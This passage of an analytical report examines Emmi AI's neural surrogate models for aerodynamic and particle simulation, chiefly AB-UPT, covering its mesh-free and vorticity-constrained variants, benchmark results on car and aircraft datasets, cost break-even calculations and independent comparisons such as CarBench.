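A solver needs a carefully made mesh because errors in one cell spread to its neighbours at every step. Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues write that the DrivAer simulations would fail or give unrealistic results on a regular grid. AB-UPT doesn't pass values from cell to cell and needs only positions. Its anchors, its query points and the points that describe the shape can come from different places.

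In the standard version, the anchors nevertheless come from the solver's mesh. According to *SMART*, this version therefore still needs a simulation mesh for every new car, though it no longer needs a solver run. The mesh also helps the prediction. Engineers or meshing software make its cells smallest near mirrors, wheels and other places with complicated flow, so a random draw from the mesh puts many anchors there.

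To do without the mesh, the researchers trained a second version directly from the car's CAD file, the digital drawing that defines its shape. They spread the surface anchors evenly over that shape and the volume anchors at random through the surrounding space. The solver had not computed values at these positions, so the researchers could not measure the anchors' errors. Instead, they adjusted the weights using only the errors at query points taken from the solver's mesh. Each query point's prediction depends on the anchors, so this also trained the network to produce useful anchors.

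The solver's mesh was thus needed only for training. To predict the flow around a new car, an engineer can give this version a CAD file and choose any query points. The change reduced accuracy by what the researchers describe as a fairly small amount, although the error for vorticity on the DrivAer more than doubled.

On its product page, Emmi AI advertises simulation "directly from CAD without costly re-meshing" and state-of-the-art accuracy. AB-UPT partly supports both claims, but the paper's best accuracy figures come from the version that takes its anchors from the solver's mesh. Emmi AI (2025) later reported that its models could also predict the forces on aircraft directly from CAD geometry in less than a second.

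### An exact rule for vorticity

Neural surrogates can produce predictions that no real fluid could. Independent query points allow AB-UPT to rule out one such error exactly, in the vorticity. If the air has velocity U = (U₁, U₂, U₃) in the directions x, y and z, its vorticity is the curl of U:

curl U = (∂U₃/∂y − ∂U₂/∂z, ∂U₁/∂z − ∂U₃/∂x, ∂U₂/∂x − ∂U₁/∂y)

Each component measures how fast the air spins around one of the three axes. The third, for example, is large where the sideways velocity changes quickly along the car's length.

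The divergence of a field measures how much more of it flows out of a small region than into it. It is the sum of the first component's derivative along x, the second's along y and the third's along z. For the curl this gives

div(curl U) = ∂²U₃/∂x∂y − ∂²U₂/∂x∂z + ∂²U₁/∂y∂z − ∂²U₃/∂y∂x + ∂²U₂/∂z∂x − ∂²U₁/∂z∂y = 0

The order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth field, so the two terms with U₃ cancel, as do those with U₂ and U₁. This means that a line following the axis of a vortex can't begin or end in mid-air. A network that predicts the three components of vorticity separately isn't constrained in this way, so its predictions will usually violate this condition.

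A common remedy is to add a penalty for breaking physical rules to the training error, which makes violations smaller but doesn't prevent them. Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues instead built the rule into a version of AB-UPT that predicts only the velocity and calculates the vorticity as its curl. The identity then holds for any velocity the network predicts.

To find the derivatives, the network predicts the velocity at six extra positions around each query point, a small distance δ forwards and backwards along each axis. For example, the derivative of U₃ along y is approximately the difference between the values of U₃ at the two positions along y, divided by 2δ. The query points must be independent, because if the extra positions influenced the anchors or one another, the differences would partly reflect that influence instead of the change in velocity.

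Because the curl is approximate, its divergence is exactly zero only if one computes it with the same formula and the same δ, so that the terms cancel apart from rounding errors. With true derivatives, the divergence is close to zero and gets closer as δ shrinks.

The method also takes more computation, since each query point needs seven velocity predictions instead of one. The researchers trained the network on the other quantities first and added the derived vorticity in a shorter second stage. They used more precise arithmetic in that stage, presumably because subtracting two nearly equal velocities magnifies rounding errors. The main comparisons with other models use the ordinary version of AB-UPT, which predicts vorticity directly and does not satisfy the rule.

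A prediction can satisfy the rule and still be wrong. Suppose the air rotates with velocity (−y, x, 0), which has vorticity (0, 0, 2). If the network predicts a velocity of (−2y, 2x, 0), the predicted vorticity is (0, 0, 4), which is twice the true value but still has zero divergence.

The rule also doesn't ensure that air is conserved. For example, a predicted velocity of (x, 0, 0) has a divergence of 1, which means that air appears from nowhere throughout the region. The velocity's curl is zero everywhere, so it still passes the vorticity test. Excluding this error would require the velocity itself to have zero divergence. AB-UPT doesn't enforce that, or the link between pressure, friction and acceleration in the Navier–Stokes equations.

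In the experiments, obeying the rule did not reliably make this version more accurate. For the DrivAer, the average size of the divergence fell from about 587 per metre per second to zero, but the relative L2 error in vorticity only fell from 33.0% to 31.4%. For the Ahmed body, the divergence also fell to zero, but the error rose from 5.2% to 5.6%.

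## What Emmi AI's own experiments found

Emmi AI's most detailed published experiments are on air flowing around cars and aircraft. The two main papers compare neural networks' predictions with solver results, but never with wind tunnel measurements. Outside researchers and another company made the simulations, but Emmi AI trained the rival models and scored the results.

### Three collections of simulated cars

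Alkin and colleagues tested AB-UPT on three public collections. All seven researchers worked at Emmi AI, and Brandstetter was also at JKU.

The simplest dataset, ShapeNet-Car, has 889 basic car shapes, each with about 3,600 points on the surface and 29,000 in the air. It includes only surface pressure and air velocity, and computing all of it would cost less than $1,000. The researchers trained on 789 cars and tested on 100, the same split as the Transolver paper.

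AhmedML contains 500 variants of the Ahmed body, each with about a million surface points and 21 million volume points, and cost an estimated $200,000 in total. DrivAerML is the collection of DrivAer saloons, 484 of which have published results. From each collection, the researchers randomly drew 400 cars for training and 50 for testing. The remaining 50 Ahmed bodies and 34 saloons formed a validation set, which developers use to compare versions of a model before the final test.

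The researchers compared AB-UPT with eight other models. PointNet processes each point separately and adds one summary of the whole shape, while Graph U-Net passes information between neighbouring points. GINO transfers the points to a regular grid. LNO, OFormer and Transolver are transformers whose attention needs fewer comparisons than a plain transformer's. The other two were a plain transformer and UPT, which the researchers gave 12 decoder layers instead of one so that it used roughly as much computation as the others. They trained every model five times from different random starting weights and reported the median result.

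These are some of the relative L2 errors, in per cent:

| Model | ShapeNet-Car, surface pressure | AhmedML, surface pressure | DrivAerML, surface pressure | DrivAerML, velocity | DrivAerML, vorticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB-UPT | 4.81 | 3.01 | 3.82 | 5.93 | 35.1 |
| Plain transformer | 4.86 | 3.41 | 4.35 | 6.21 | 47.9 |
| Transolver | 6.46 | 3.45 | 4.81 | 6.78 | 38.4 |
| OFormer | 7.05 | 3.55 | 4.48 | 6.64 | 60.4 |
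| UPT | 6.41 | 4.25 | 7.44 | 8.74 | 90.2 |
| GINO | 13.27 | 7.90 | 13.03 | 40.58 | 98.5 |
| Graph U-Net | 10.33 | 6.42 | 16.13 | 17.98 | 330 |
| LNO | 9.05 | 12.91 | 20.51 | 23.27 | 173 |
| PointNet | 12.01 | 8.51 | 23.26 | 28.12 | 880 |

AB-UPT has the lowest error in every column. Its lead over the plain transformer is only 1% on ShapeNet-Car, but on DrivAer its pressure error is 12% lower and its velocity error 5% lower. AB-UPT is also much faster than the plain transformer, which is a more important difference than its accuracy.

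Some of AB-UPT's lead may come from its size. In the DrivAer test it had 8.8 million weights, while the plain transformer and Transolver had 5.5 million each.

Every model has a large vorticity error on the DrivAer, including AB-UPT, which has the lowest at 35%. A network that predicted zero everywhere would have an error of exactly 100%, because its error would be the same size as the field. PointNet, Graph U-Net and LNO have even larger errors.

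Much of that error seems to be concentrated in a few places. The relative L1 error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true values, so it gives less weight to extreme errors than the L2 error does. In the earlier example, with 100 wrong points out of a million, the L2 error was 1%, but the L1 error would be 0.01%. Another AB-UPT model that the researchers trained on the DrivAer had an L2 error of 33.0% for vorticity and an L1 error of 15.7%. The model therefore predicts most of the air around the car better than the L2 score suggests, although the worst regions may be the ones that interest an aerodynamicist.

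### Whether the comparison was fair

Developers have an incentive to put less effort into rival models than into their own when comparing them, and Alkin and colleagues took several precautions against this. They tried a range of learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment to a model's weights) for most of the rivals, but used one fixed value for AB-UPT. They also repeated the ShapeNet-Car tests with the settings from the Transolver paper. Their version of Transolver had a median pressure error of 7.21%, slightly lower than the 7.45% its creators had published. Their version of GINO did worse than the published one, at 9.32% against 8.10%.

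The AB-UPT experiments leave out one strong competitor, Transolver++. It had no public code, so the researchers rebuilt it from the description in its paper. They excluded their version because it did worse than the original Transolver, which contradicted the published results. The experiments therefore can't show whether AB-UPT is more accurate than a working Transolver++.

The paper gives conflicting figures for GINO's pressure error on the DrivAer. The main table has 13.03%, but an appendix has 3.03%, which would beat AB-UPT. The appendix figure is probably missing a digit, since GINO's other results are poor.

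The researchers used published errors for DoMINO, an Nvidia model, instead of training it themselves. They retrained AB-UPT on the split of the DrivAer cars that DoMINO's developers had used, in which a fifth of the test cars had drag forces outside the training range. AB-UPT's surface-pressure error was 3.76%, against 15.05% for DoMINO. AB-UPT's error on the random split was 3.82%, so the out-of-range cars did not noticeably raise its average error. Those cars were still variants of the same saloon, so this was a mild out-of-distribution test.

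The same comparison gives velocity errors for each direction. AB-UPT's were 4.4% along the car, 3.0% sideways and 2.6% vertically, while DoMINO's were 24%, 50% and 46%. The two sets of numbers may not have the same meaning. If each of AB-UPT's errors is relative to the full velocity, they combine to

√(4.43² + 3.04² + 2.61²) = 5.97%

This is very close to the 5.93% in the main table. The friction errors also combine to nearly the right total. DoMINO's larger sideways and vertical errors seem instead to be measured relative to the sideways or vertical speed alone, which is much smaller than the full speed. If so, the table exaggerates AB-UPT's advantage in those two directions. The pressure comparison doesn't have this problem, because pressure has no direction.

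### Drag, cost and predictions without a mesh

Alkin and colleagues also calculated drag and lift from AB-UPT's predictions for the whole surface of each DrivAer test car. They describe the resulting coefficients as near-perfect, based on the coefficient of determination, R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the solver's value for a car, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of the solver's values. R² is 1 if the model predicts every value exactly and 0 if it always predicts the average.

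For a given R², the typical error is larger when the cars differ more in drag. If the drag coefficients of the test cars have a standard deviation of 20 counts, an R² of 0.99 means a typical error of 20 × √(1 − 0.99) = 2 counts, which is about the accuracy carmakers want. If the standard deviation is 60 counts, the same R² means a typical error of 6 counts. A high R² therefore shows that AB-UPT can distinguish cars with high drag from those with low drag, but not necessarily that it can predict which of two similar mirrors would produce less drag.

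Training on one Nvidia H100 data-centre processor took about three hours for ShapeNet-Car and seven for each of the other collections. It needed only 4 gigabytes of the processor's memory. For *CarBench* (2025), an outside benchmark, Emmi AI's researchers reported a training time of about 5 hours and 40 minutes.

The version of AB-UPT that works from a CAD file had a surface-pressure error of 4.14% on the DrivAer, compared with 3.82% for the standard version. That is still lower than the plain transformer's error with the solver's mesh. The velocity error rose from 5.93% to 6.64%, and the vorticity error rose to 76.5%, not far below the 100% error from predicting zero everywhere. An engineer could therefore skip the mesh with little loss of accuracy when only surface pressure matters, but not when studying the vortices behind the car.

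### SUVs with rotating wheels

In October 2025 Emmi AI extended these tests to SUVs and aircraft in *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications*. All five researchers worked at the company, including its chief executive, Dennis Just. The simulations came from Luminary Cloud, a company with its own solver.

The car collection, SHIFT-SUV, contains 3,992 simulations of the AeroSUV, a generic design from FKFS, a vehicle research institute in Stuttgart. Honda helped choose the ranges for the ten shape changes, such as ride height and windscreen angle. Half of the cars are estates and half are fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. The simulations include a moving road and rotating wheels, so the airflow is closer to normal driving than in the DrivAer collection.

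Half of the simulations are at quarter scale, because Luminary Cloud used them to check its solver against FKFS's wind tunnel measurements of a quarter-scale model. Emmi AI used the other 1,996 simulations, which are at full scale and have about 45 million mesh cells each. It assigned 80% to training, 10% to validation and 10%, or roughly 200 cars, to testing.

For estates, AB-UPT's average error in surface pressure was 7.37 pascals, compared with 7.70 for the plain transformer, 8.04 for Transolver and 42.85 for DoMINO. Training took 13.5 hours for AB-UPT, 16.5 for the plain transformer, 9.5 for Transolver and 35 for DoMINO. The researchers took each model's settings from earlier papers instead of tuning them for the SUVs, so the settings may have suited some models better than others. A larger AB-UPT, with tokens of 384 numbers instead of 192, reduced the error to 6.47 pascals after 22.3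 hours of training, but the researchers trained it only once.

The paper gives the larger model's relative pressure error as 0.0064%, which looks hundreds of times better than the errors on the DrivAer. Most of that difference comes from the divisor. An error of 6.47 pascals is 0.0064% of about 101,000 pascals, which is the normal pressure of the atmosphere. The atmosphere pushes on every side of the car and contributes nothing to drag. A more useful comparison is with the pressure that air exerts when the car brings it to a stop:

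½ρv² = ½ × 1.2 × 30² = 540 pascals

with a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre and the simulated speed of 30 metres per second. The average error is about 1.2% of that pressure. This is a good result, but a much more ordinary one. The relative L2 errors for friction and velocity, which don't include the atmosphere, were about 6% and 3%.

Emmi AI's *AB-UPT Sets New Benchmarks Across Major CFD Datasets* (2025) reports an average drag error below 1% for the SUVs. Lift was harder to predict for the estates. The air pushed most of them down with more than 200 newtons of force, but it pushed a few down much less or lifted them by up to 100 newtons. The model made its larger errors on these few, which the researchers attribute to the small number of such cars in the training set. A random split therefore doesn't guarantee that the training set includes similar cars for every test car, and an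 average over 200 cars can hide larger errors on the few that lack them.

The researchers also compared their best, median and worst predictions for fastbacks with the solver's results. They report that even the worst looks the same as the solver's result on a coloured pressure map, and that the errors are visible only on a separate map of the differences. This is a weak test, because an error of a few pascals is invisible on a colour scale that covers the full range of pressures on a car.

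A full prediction for one SUV took 33.6 seconds. Predicting only the surface, which is enough to calculate drag and lift, took 2.1 seconds.

### Aircraft close to the speed of sound

SHIFT-Wing, the aircraft collection, has 1,698 simulations of a wing and fuselage based on NASA's Common Research Model, a generic airliner. Seven parameters change the shape, and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air varies from 0 to 4 degrees. The aircraft flies at Mach 0.5, half the speed of sound, in 1,138 simulations and at Mach 0.85, a typical cruising speed for an airliner, in the other 560. At Mach 0.85, the air over parts of the wing becomes supersonic and then slows abruptly in a shock, where the pressure jumps over a very short distance.

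Luminary Cloud modelled all the turbulence in these flows instead of using a hybrid method as it did for the SUVs, so the networks' targets are less reliable where the air separates from the wing.

Emmi AI trained a separate AB-UPT for each speed, again with 80% of the simulations for training and 10% for testing. At Mach 0.85, that meant 448 training cases and about 56 test cases. The models needed more precise arithmetic than those for the SUVs, which increased training time. To limit the increase, the researchers halved the number of anchors in each branch to about 8,000. Each model took about 25 hours to train.

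The predicted forces closely matched the solver's. R² was 1.00 for both drag and lift at both speeds, and no test aircraft had an error above 2%. The predicted fields were less accurate, with a relative L2 error of about 18% for surface friction and 12% for velocity. The forces can still be accurate because lift comes almost entirely from pressure, which the model predicted well, and because local friction errors can cancel out.

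After equal numbers of training steps at Mach 0.85, AB-UPT's average surface-pressure error was 18.6 pascals, compared with 19.3 for the plain transformer and 30.7 for Transolver. Longer training reduced AB-UPT's error to 17.7. But at Mach 0.5, DoMINO had a slightly lower friction error than AB-UPT, even though its pressure errors were more than 30 times as large as AB-UPT's. All the models' friction errors at that speed were within about 2% of one another, possibly because of a limit in the data rather than in the networks.

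The researchers compared the predicted pressure with the solver's along slices of the wing near the fuselage, halfway along and near the tip. For the worst-predicted test aircraft at Mach 0.85, two of the three slices matched well, but the third was wrong. The total lift was still within 2%, so an engineer who looked only at lift might not notice the error. The pressure along a wing matters because it determines where the structure has to carry the load.

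### A mesh that contains part of the answer

In the main SHIFT-Wing results, the network's input points give it a strong hint about where the shocks are. The points come from the mesh of Luminary Cloud's solver, which refines the mesh while it computes the flow. It finds a rough solution, adds small cells where the pressure changes sharply, and repeats, so the finished mesh has many points around each shock. An engineer with a new wing wouldn't have that hint without running the solver first. The car results share this weakness to a lesser degree.

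The researchers tested the model trained on the solver's mesh on the same wings, but with points spread evenly over the surface, as in an ordinary CAD file. Its force predictions became much worse. They then trained a new model in the same way as the CAD version for the DrivAer. This model again predicted the forces very well, and it computed drag and lift from 200,000 surface points in 0.6 seconds.

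The second model is therefore the better evidence that AB-UPT can help design aircraft. The first model's failure also matters to customers because they could easily make the same mistake of training on solver meshes and then using CAD files.

In another experiment, the researchers reduced the number of training simulations at Mach 0.85. Errors in predicted lift grew steadily, but the predictions remained accurate with only 56 simulations. This is encouraging for companies that can't run hundreds of simulations, though the test covered a single family of wings and a smooth range of angles.

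The SHIFT experiments also give mixed evidence on whether one model can cover several kinds of design. Training on estates and fastbacks together reduced the pressure error for estates from 8.60 to 7.73 pascals, with the same number of training steps. But adding quarter-scale cars made training unstable. A model trained on both flight speeds predicted pressure slightly less accurately than two separate models that together took the same number of steps. The researchers suggest that the airflow at Mach 0.5 and Mach 0.85 is too different for training on one to help predict the other.

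These experiments support using AB-UPT to compare many variants of a design that a solver has already covered well. Engineers would still need solvers to produce training data and to check unusual designs, like the estates with little downforce. Emmi AI's announcement goes further than these results by calling AB-UPT "capable of replacing traditional CFD solvers" in design work.

### Wings outside the training range

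SHIFT-Wing's random test cases don't show how AB-UPT would handle a new type of wing. *Going with the Speed of Sound*, which JKU lists among its publications and dates to 26 November 2025, addresses this with a new public dataset of about 30,000 simulations. They cover three-dimensional wings at transonic speeds, where some of the air is supersonic and some isn't. Most earlier aircraft datasets contained only two-dimensional wing sections at lower speeds, so they left out effects such as wingtip vortices.

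The researchers tested AB-UPT, Transolver and other models on shapes and flight conditions outside the training range. AB-UPT did best, and it also reproduced the trade-off between drag and lift for wings it had not been trained on. Engineers describe this trade-off with a Pareto front, the set of designs for which no other design has both more lift and less drag.

AB-UPT's fronts for the new wings were approximations. They can still be useful in early design, since a model that overestimated every wing's drag by 5% would rank the wings correctly. Errors that vary from wing to wing are more harmful because they can change the ranking. If wings A and B had the same lift and drags of 2.00 and 2.04, a model that overestimated A's drag by 3% and predicted B's correctly would rank B ahead of A. An engineer would therefore still need a solver to decide between the best candidates.

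### Particles in hoppers and fluidised beds

NeuralDEM dates from November 2024, a few weeks before the company was founded. Alkin and Brandstetter developed it with Tobias Kronlachner, Samuele Papa, Stefan Pirker and Thomas Lichtenegger. Pirker and Lichtenegger specialised in particle flows at JKU, so the university contributed much of the expertise. ML Anthology's *Kronlachner, Tobias* page lists it as a 2025 workshop paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

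The solver it imitates uses the discrete element method (DEM), which calculates the forces between individual grains whenever they touch. Contacts are very brief, so the time steps have to be tiny, and an industrial process can involve hundreds of thousands of grains. The test cases included a hopper, a funnel-shaped container that slowly empties through the bottom, and a fluidised bed, in which gas blown in from below keeps the particles moving like a boiling liquid. For the fluidised bed, the solver also has to compute the gas flow with CFD and exchange forces between the gas and the grains at every step.

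Like UPT, NeuralDEM predicts continuous fields instead of following each grain. This avoids a problem with tracking individual grains, which is that a tiny error in one collision changes all the later ones. Its additional branches predict how the material behaves as a whole, such as how it mixes. Plant operators want to know how fast the hopper empties or how well the bed mixes, which depend on averages over many grains, and they rarely need to know where a particular grain is.

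In the largest test, NeuralDEM simulated a fluidised bed with 500,000 particles and 160,000 gas cells for 28 seconds. Its developers describe the simulation as real-time, meaning the network can keep up with the physical process. Emmi AI released the model and its data publicly in September 2025 and calls NeuralDEM the first end-to-end deep-learning alternative to combined CFD and DEM simulations. The release makes the result easier to check, but covers only a few standard set-ups and doesn't show that the model would work in a factory with differently shaped equipment.

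### Turbulence in fusion plasma

GyroSwin, which Fabian Paischer, Gianluca Galletti and colleagues published in October 2025, is even further from ordinary product design. JKU, the UK Atomic Energy Authority and Emmi AI worked on it together. A fusion reactor has to keep a plasma, an extremely hot gas of charged particles, inside a magnetic field. Turbulence carries heat out of the plasma, so reactor designers need to predict how much escapes.

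The solver describes the plasma in five dimensions, three for position and two for velocity. Simulating fine detail requires a lot of computation because doubling the resolution in every dimension produces 2⁵ = 32 times as many cells, compared with eight times as many in three dimensions. Researchers therefore often use simplified models that leave out some of the interactions in the turbulence.

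GyroSwin is a transformer that predicts the full five-dimensional state. It limits comparisons by computing attention within small regions of the grid instead of among anchors. According to its developers, it predicted the escaping heat better than widely used simplified models and needed about a thousandth of the full solver's computation. They tested versions with up to a billion weights, more than 100 times as many as AB-UPT had in the DrivAer test. The work shows that the research group could build surrogates for very different physics, but it isn't evidence of how accurate AB-UPT or any other product for engineers is.

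### When a surrogate pays for itself

Suppose that training a surrogate needs K simulations, each costing c, and that engineers later want results for N new designs. With a solver alone, they pay Nc. With a surrogate, they pay Kc for the training data, and they probably still check some fraction f of the new designs with the solver, which costs fNc. If the cost of training and running the network is small enough to ignore, the two approaches cost the same when

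Nc = Kc + fNc

and therefore

N = K / (1 − f)

Alkin and colleagues used 400 training simulations for the DrivAer. If engineers check every tenth new design with the solver, the break-even point is 400/0.9, or about 445 designs. Including the validation and test cars, which also needed solver runs, brings the total to 484 simulations and the break-even point to 538 designs. If engineers trusted the surrogate less and checked half of the new designs, the break-even point would be 800, counting only the training simulations.

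Ignoring the training cost is reasonable here. The researchers estimate that a DrivAer simulation costs about $2,000. Even at $10 an hour for the processor, seven hours of training would cost $70, less than 4% of the cost of one simulation.

The savings grow with the number of designs. For 1,000 designs, the solver alone would cost $2 million, while the surrogate would need 400 + 100 = 500 simulations and cost $1 million. For 10,000 designs, the surrogate would need 1,400 simulations and cost $2.8 million instead of $20 million. The cost could never fall by more than a factor of ten, because the solver still checks a tenth of the designs.

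A company that already has suitable simulations can set K to zero and save money from the first design. The wing experiment with 56 training simulations would break even after only 63 designs, if its larger errors were acceptable. Simulations like those in ShapeNet-Car cost about a dollar each, so engineers would save little money however many designs they test.

The formula also assumes that one surrogate works for all the new designs. If a carmaker wanted 200 variants of each of five body styles, and each style needed its own surrogate trained on 400 simulations, it would run 2,000 simulations for training and another 100 as checks. Simulating every variant directly would take only 1,000. It therefore matters that estates and fastbacks could share a surrogate and that the two flight speeds apparently couldn't.

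A surrogate can be worth building for the time it saves, even when it doesn't save money. A company can run the training simulations in parallel before a design project begins, and its designers then get an answer in seconds instead of waiting a day or two for each change.

### Support for the three advertised uses

Emmi AI advertised its models for fluid dynamics, heat transfer and material stress testing. By the time of the sale, it had published substantial evidence for the fluid dynamics claim, with five collections of car and aircraft simulations in the two main AB-UPT papers, the transonic wings, and the gas flow in NeuralDEM. Nearly all of the AB-UPT work concerned air flowing around an object, so it is weaker evidence for flow inside pipes, pumps or engines, though the original UPT had done well on a simple flow through a pipe.

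These AB-UPT experiments on cars and aircraft don't test heat transfer. The five datasets contain pressure, friction and air motion but no temperatures, so the results don't show whether AB-UPT could predict how a brake disc cools. GyroSwin predicts heat flow in a turbulent magnetised plasma, which has little in common with heat passing through a metal part.

The same experiments offer even less support for material stress testing, which concerns the forces inside a solid part and whether it bends or breaks. The "wall shear stress" in their tables is the friction of the air on the surface. The solvers treated the cars and wings as rigid, so the networks had no data on internal forces, bending or breaking. NeuralDEM comes somewhat closer because its solver calculates forces between solid grains, but it predicts how the material moves as a whole, not whether anything breaks.

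## What outside researchers found

The most detailed outside test of AB-UPT is *CarBench*, a comparison of eleven neural networks that first appeared in December 2025. Four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Toyota Research Institute wrote it, and the Toyota institute funded the work. Most later comparisons come from researchers presenting their own new models, who had a reason to want AB-UPT to perform worse.

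### Eleven models and 8,121 cars

The CarBench team used DrivAerNet++, a dataset that two of the team's members had helped to build. It has usable results for 8,121 cars: 5,332 fastbacks, 1,403 notchbacks (the body style of the DrivAer saloon) and 1,386 estates. Some have the smooth underbody of an electric car, and some have open wheels while others have closed ones. The wheels rotate in the simulations. The cars vary much more than those in Emmi AI's DrivAer tests, which were all variants of a single saloon.

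The simulations were also much simpler. The solver modelled all the turbulence instead of computing the larger eddies. The whole collection took a little over three million processor hours, or about 370 per car, compared with about 61,000 per car in the DrivAer collection.

The team trained the networks on 5,819 cars and tested them on 1,154. Each network predicted the pressure at 10,000 points on a car's surface. CarBench doesn't score drag, lift, friction or the surrounding air, so it covers only part of what AB-UPT can predict.

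| Model | Relative L2 error (%) | Peak memory (GB) | Time per car (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB-UPT, weights from Emmi AI | 13.58 | 0.27 | 30.7 |
| Transolver, large | 14.57 | 1.68 | 28.4 |
| Transolver | 15.03 | 1.51 | 29.8 |
| AB-UPT, retrained by the CarBench team | 15.39 | – | – |
| Transolver++ | 15.73 | 1.30 | 28.5 |
| PointTransformer | 19.09 | 6.65 | 95.7 |
| RegDGCNN | 20.06 | 27.11 | 232.0 |
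| PointNet, large | 24.36 | 1.50 | 8.3 |
| PointMAE | 27.13 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| NeuralOperator | 30.16 | 0.04 | 2.1 |
| PointNet | 38.03 | 0.29 | 1.5 |

The eleventh model, TripNet, had an error of about 16%.

With Emmi AI's weights, AB-UPT was the most accurate. It was about as fast as the Transolver models, since a difference of two thousandths of a second doesn't matter to an engineer. It needed less than a quarter of their memory, partly because this small version had only 512 anchors. Attention among the anchors and from 10,000 query points to them takes about 5.4 million comparisons per layer (512² + 10,000 × 512), while full attention among 10,000 points would take 100 million.

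AB-UPT's error of 13.6% was more than three times the 3.8% that Emmi AI reported for the DrivAer. Most of the difference probably comes from the data, because Transolver's error also roughly tripled, from 4.8% to 15.0%. AB-UPT's errors varied widely across the surface. Half of its predictions were within about 7 pascals of the solver's value, but 1% were off by more than about 94 pascals. Both figures were the lowest of any model.

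The team also checked whether the networks could predict a whole surface, which has about 455,000 points. On a sample of 61 cars, AB-UPT's error rose only from 13.1% to 13.5%. When the team instead made 10,000 predictions and interpolated between them, the error was 26.9%. The other leading models also kept their accuracy, but the Transolvers needed dozens of passes for each car. AB-UPT could reuse one encoding of the car for every point, as Emmi AI had claimed.

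### Two scores for one design

AB-UPT's first place in CarBench depends on trained weights supplied by Johannes Brandstetter and Richard Kurle of Emmi AI. Kurle also advised the CarBench team on benchmarking methods. The team ran the weights on the test cars with its own software and confirmed the score. This shows that Emmi AI didn't miscalculate the error, but it doesn't check how the model was trained. The team warns that AB-UPT's training budget was not strictly comparable with those of the models the team trained itself.

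In a revised version, the team trained the same design from scratch, following Emmi AI's documented settings as closely as it could. The error was 15.39%, which is 13% higher than with the supplied weights and puts AB-UPT behind two versions of Transolver. AB-UPT practically tied with the ordinary Transolver, with the same mean squared error and a slightly lower average absolute error.

The gap between the two AB-UPT scores could come from chance, an undocumented setting or a difference in the training data. The team trained most models only once, so it had little evidence of how much scores vary by chance. When it repeated one Transolver run, the mean squared error changed by 2%, whereas the two AB-UPT models differ by 8%. This suggests that chance is not the whole explanation, though one repeat of a different model is weak evidence.

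The supplied weights beat the large Transolver on 88.6% of the 1,154 test cars, so their lead did not depend on a few cars. However, the revision reduced AB-UPT's apparent advantage in R² by lowering its score from 0.9675 to 0.9607, only slightly above the large Transolver's 0.9595. The earlier figure seems to have been an average of separate values for each car, while the other models' figures pooled the points from all cars.

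There is no sign that the team favoured its own work, since RegDGCNN and TripNet, which members of the team had helped to create, both finished behind AB-UPT. The supplied weights are a fair guide to what Emmi AI's specialists could achieve for a customer, but the retrained model better indicates what a company could achieve by training AB-UPT itself from the published description.

### Body styles missing from the training data

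CarBench also trained networks on one or two body styles and tested them on the rest. It tested only Transolver and Transolver++ this way, so the results don't show how AB-UPT handles unfamiliar shapes. After training on the other two styles, Transolver's error was 17.3% for notchbacks, not much worse than its usual 15.0%, but 23.9% for estates and 48.9% for fastbacks. The fastback test had only 2,231 training cars, compared with about 5,400 in the other two tests, so part of the fastback error may come from a lack of data rather than the unfamiliar shape.

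In *Distance-Aware Attention and Wall-Distance Expert Routing for Transformer-Based 3D Flow Prediction*, Kim, Yang and Kang (2026) tested AB-UPT outside its training range. After training on 50 cars, the model had a surface-pressure error of 6.89% on an ordinary test split and 15.64% on a split that required extrapolation. The researchers had removed the model's geometry branch to save time. They write that this made only a small difference in early trials, but those trials may not have included extrapolation, where information about the shape could matter more.

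Air very close to a car behaves differently from air further out, but AB-UPT receives no direct information about a point's distance from the surface. Kim and his co-authors also improved the design by using that distance to adjust each point's query and to choose which part of the network processes the point. With 300 training cars, this cut the error by 33.1% for pressure in the air and 18.6% for velocity. The same additions cut both errors by about 21% in Transolver-3, a newer member of the Transolver family. On DrivAerNet++, the additions reduced the pressure error for an unseen body style by up to 14.2%, which is useful but too small to make up for an error that doubles.

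### Comparisons by the makers of rival models

Between December 2025 and September 2026, researchers presented at least four new models that matched or beat AB-UPT on most measures. In its papers, Emmi AI reported that AB-UPT came first on most measures. Researchers have little reason to publish a new model that loses, so how they trained AB-UPT for the comparison matters more than which model did better.

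Nvidia's *GeoTransolver* (2025) is a version of Transolver that feeds in information about the shape again at every layer. It had a lower error than AB-UPT in 14 of 16 comparisons on Luminary Cloud's SUV and aircraft data. AB-UPT had a tiny lead in the other two, which were air pressure around estates and surface pressure on wings at Mach 0.85. For surface pressure on the SUVs, GeoTransolver's error was 11% lower on estates and 12% lower on fastbacks.

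Nvidia's researchers took AB-UPT's error figures from *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* instead of running the model themselves, and they used the same split between training and test cases. They trained GeoTransolver for up to 500 passes through the SUV data, twice as many as AB-UPT had. On the wings, GeoTransolver had the harder task, because one model covered both flight speeds while Emmi AI had trained a separate AB-UPT model for each.

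The copied velocity errors are especially hard to interpret. At Mach 0.5, Nvidia's table lists errors of 1.9% for GeoTransolver, 3.6% for Transolver and 9.6% for AB-UPT. But when Emmi AI trained Transolver and AB-UPT for the same number of steps, Transolver's average velocity error was 28% higher than AB-UPT's. Either Nvidia trained Transolver far better than Emmi AI did, or the two teams calculated the error differently. In the second case, AB-UPT's higher velocity error in Nvidia's table may mean very little.

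*SMART* reports its own runs of AB-UPT, which makes its comparison more useful. It tests both the version that takes its anchors from the solver's mesh and the one that needs no mesh. SMART needs no mesh either, so the second version is its closest counterpart. That version's error was within 5% of SMART's in six of the eight columns of results, but 39% and 169% higher in the other two. The mesh-based version's error was at most 25% higher than SMART's. Emmi AI also found that giving up the mesh can greatly reduce accuracy for some quantities. *SMART* reduces every simulation to about 16,000 points on the surface and 16,000 in the air, so the comparison didn't test AB-UPT's ability to handle very large meshes.

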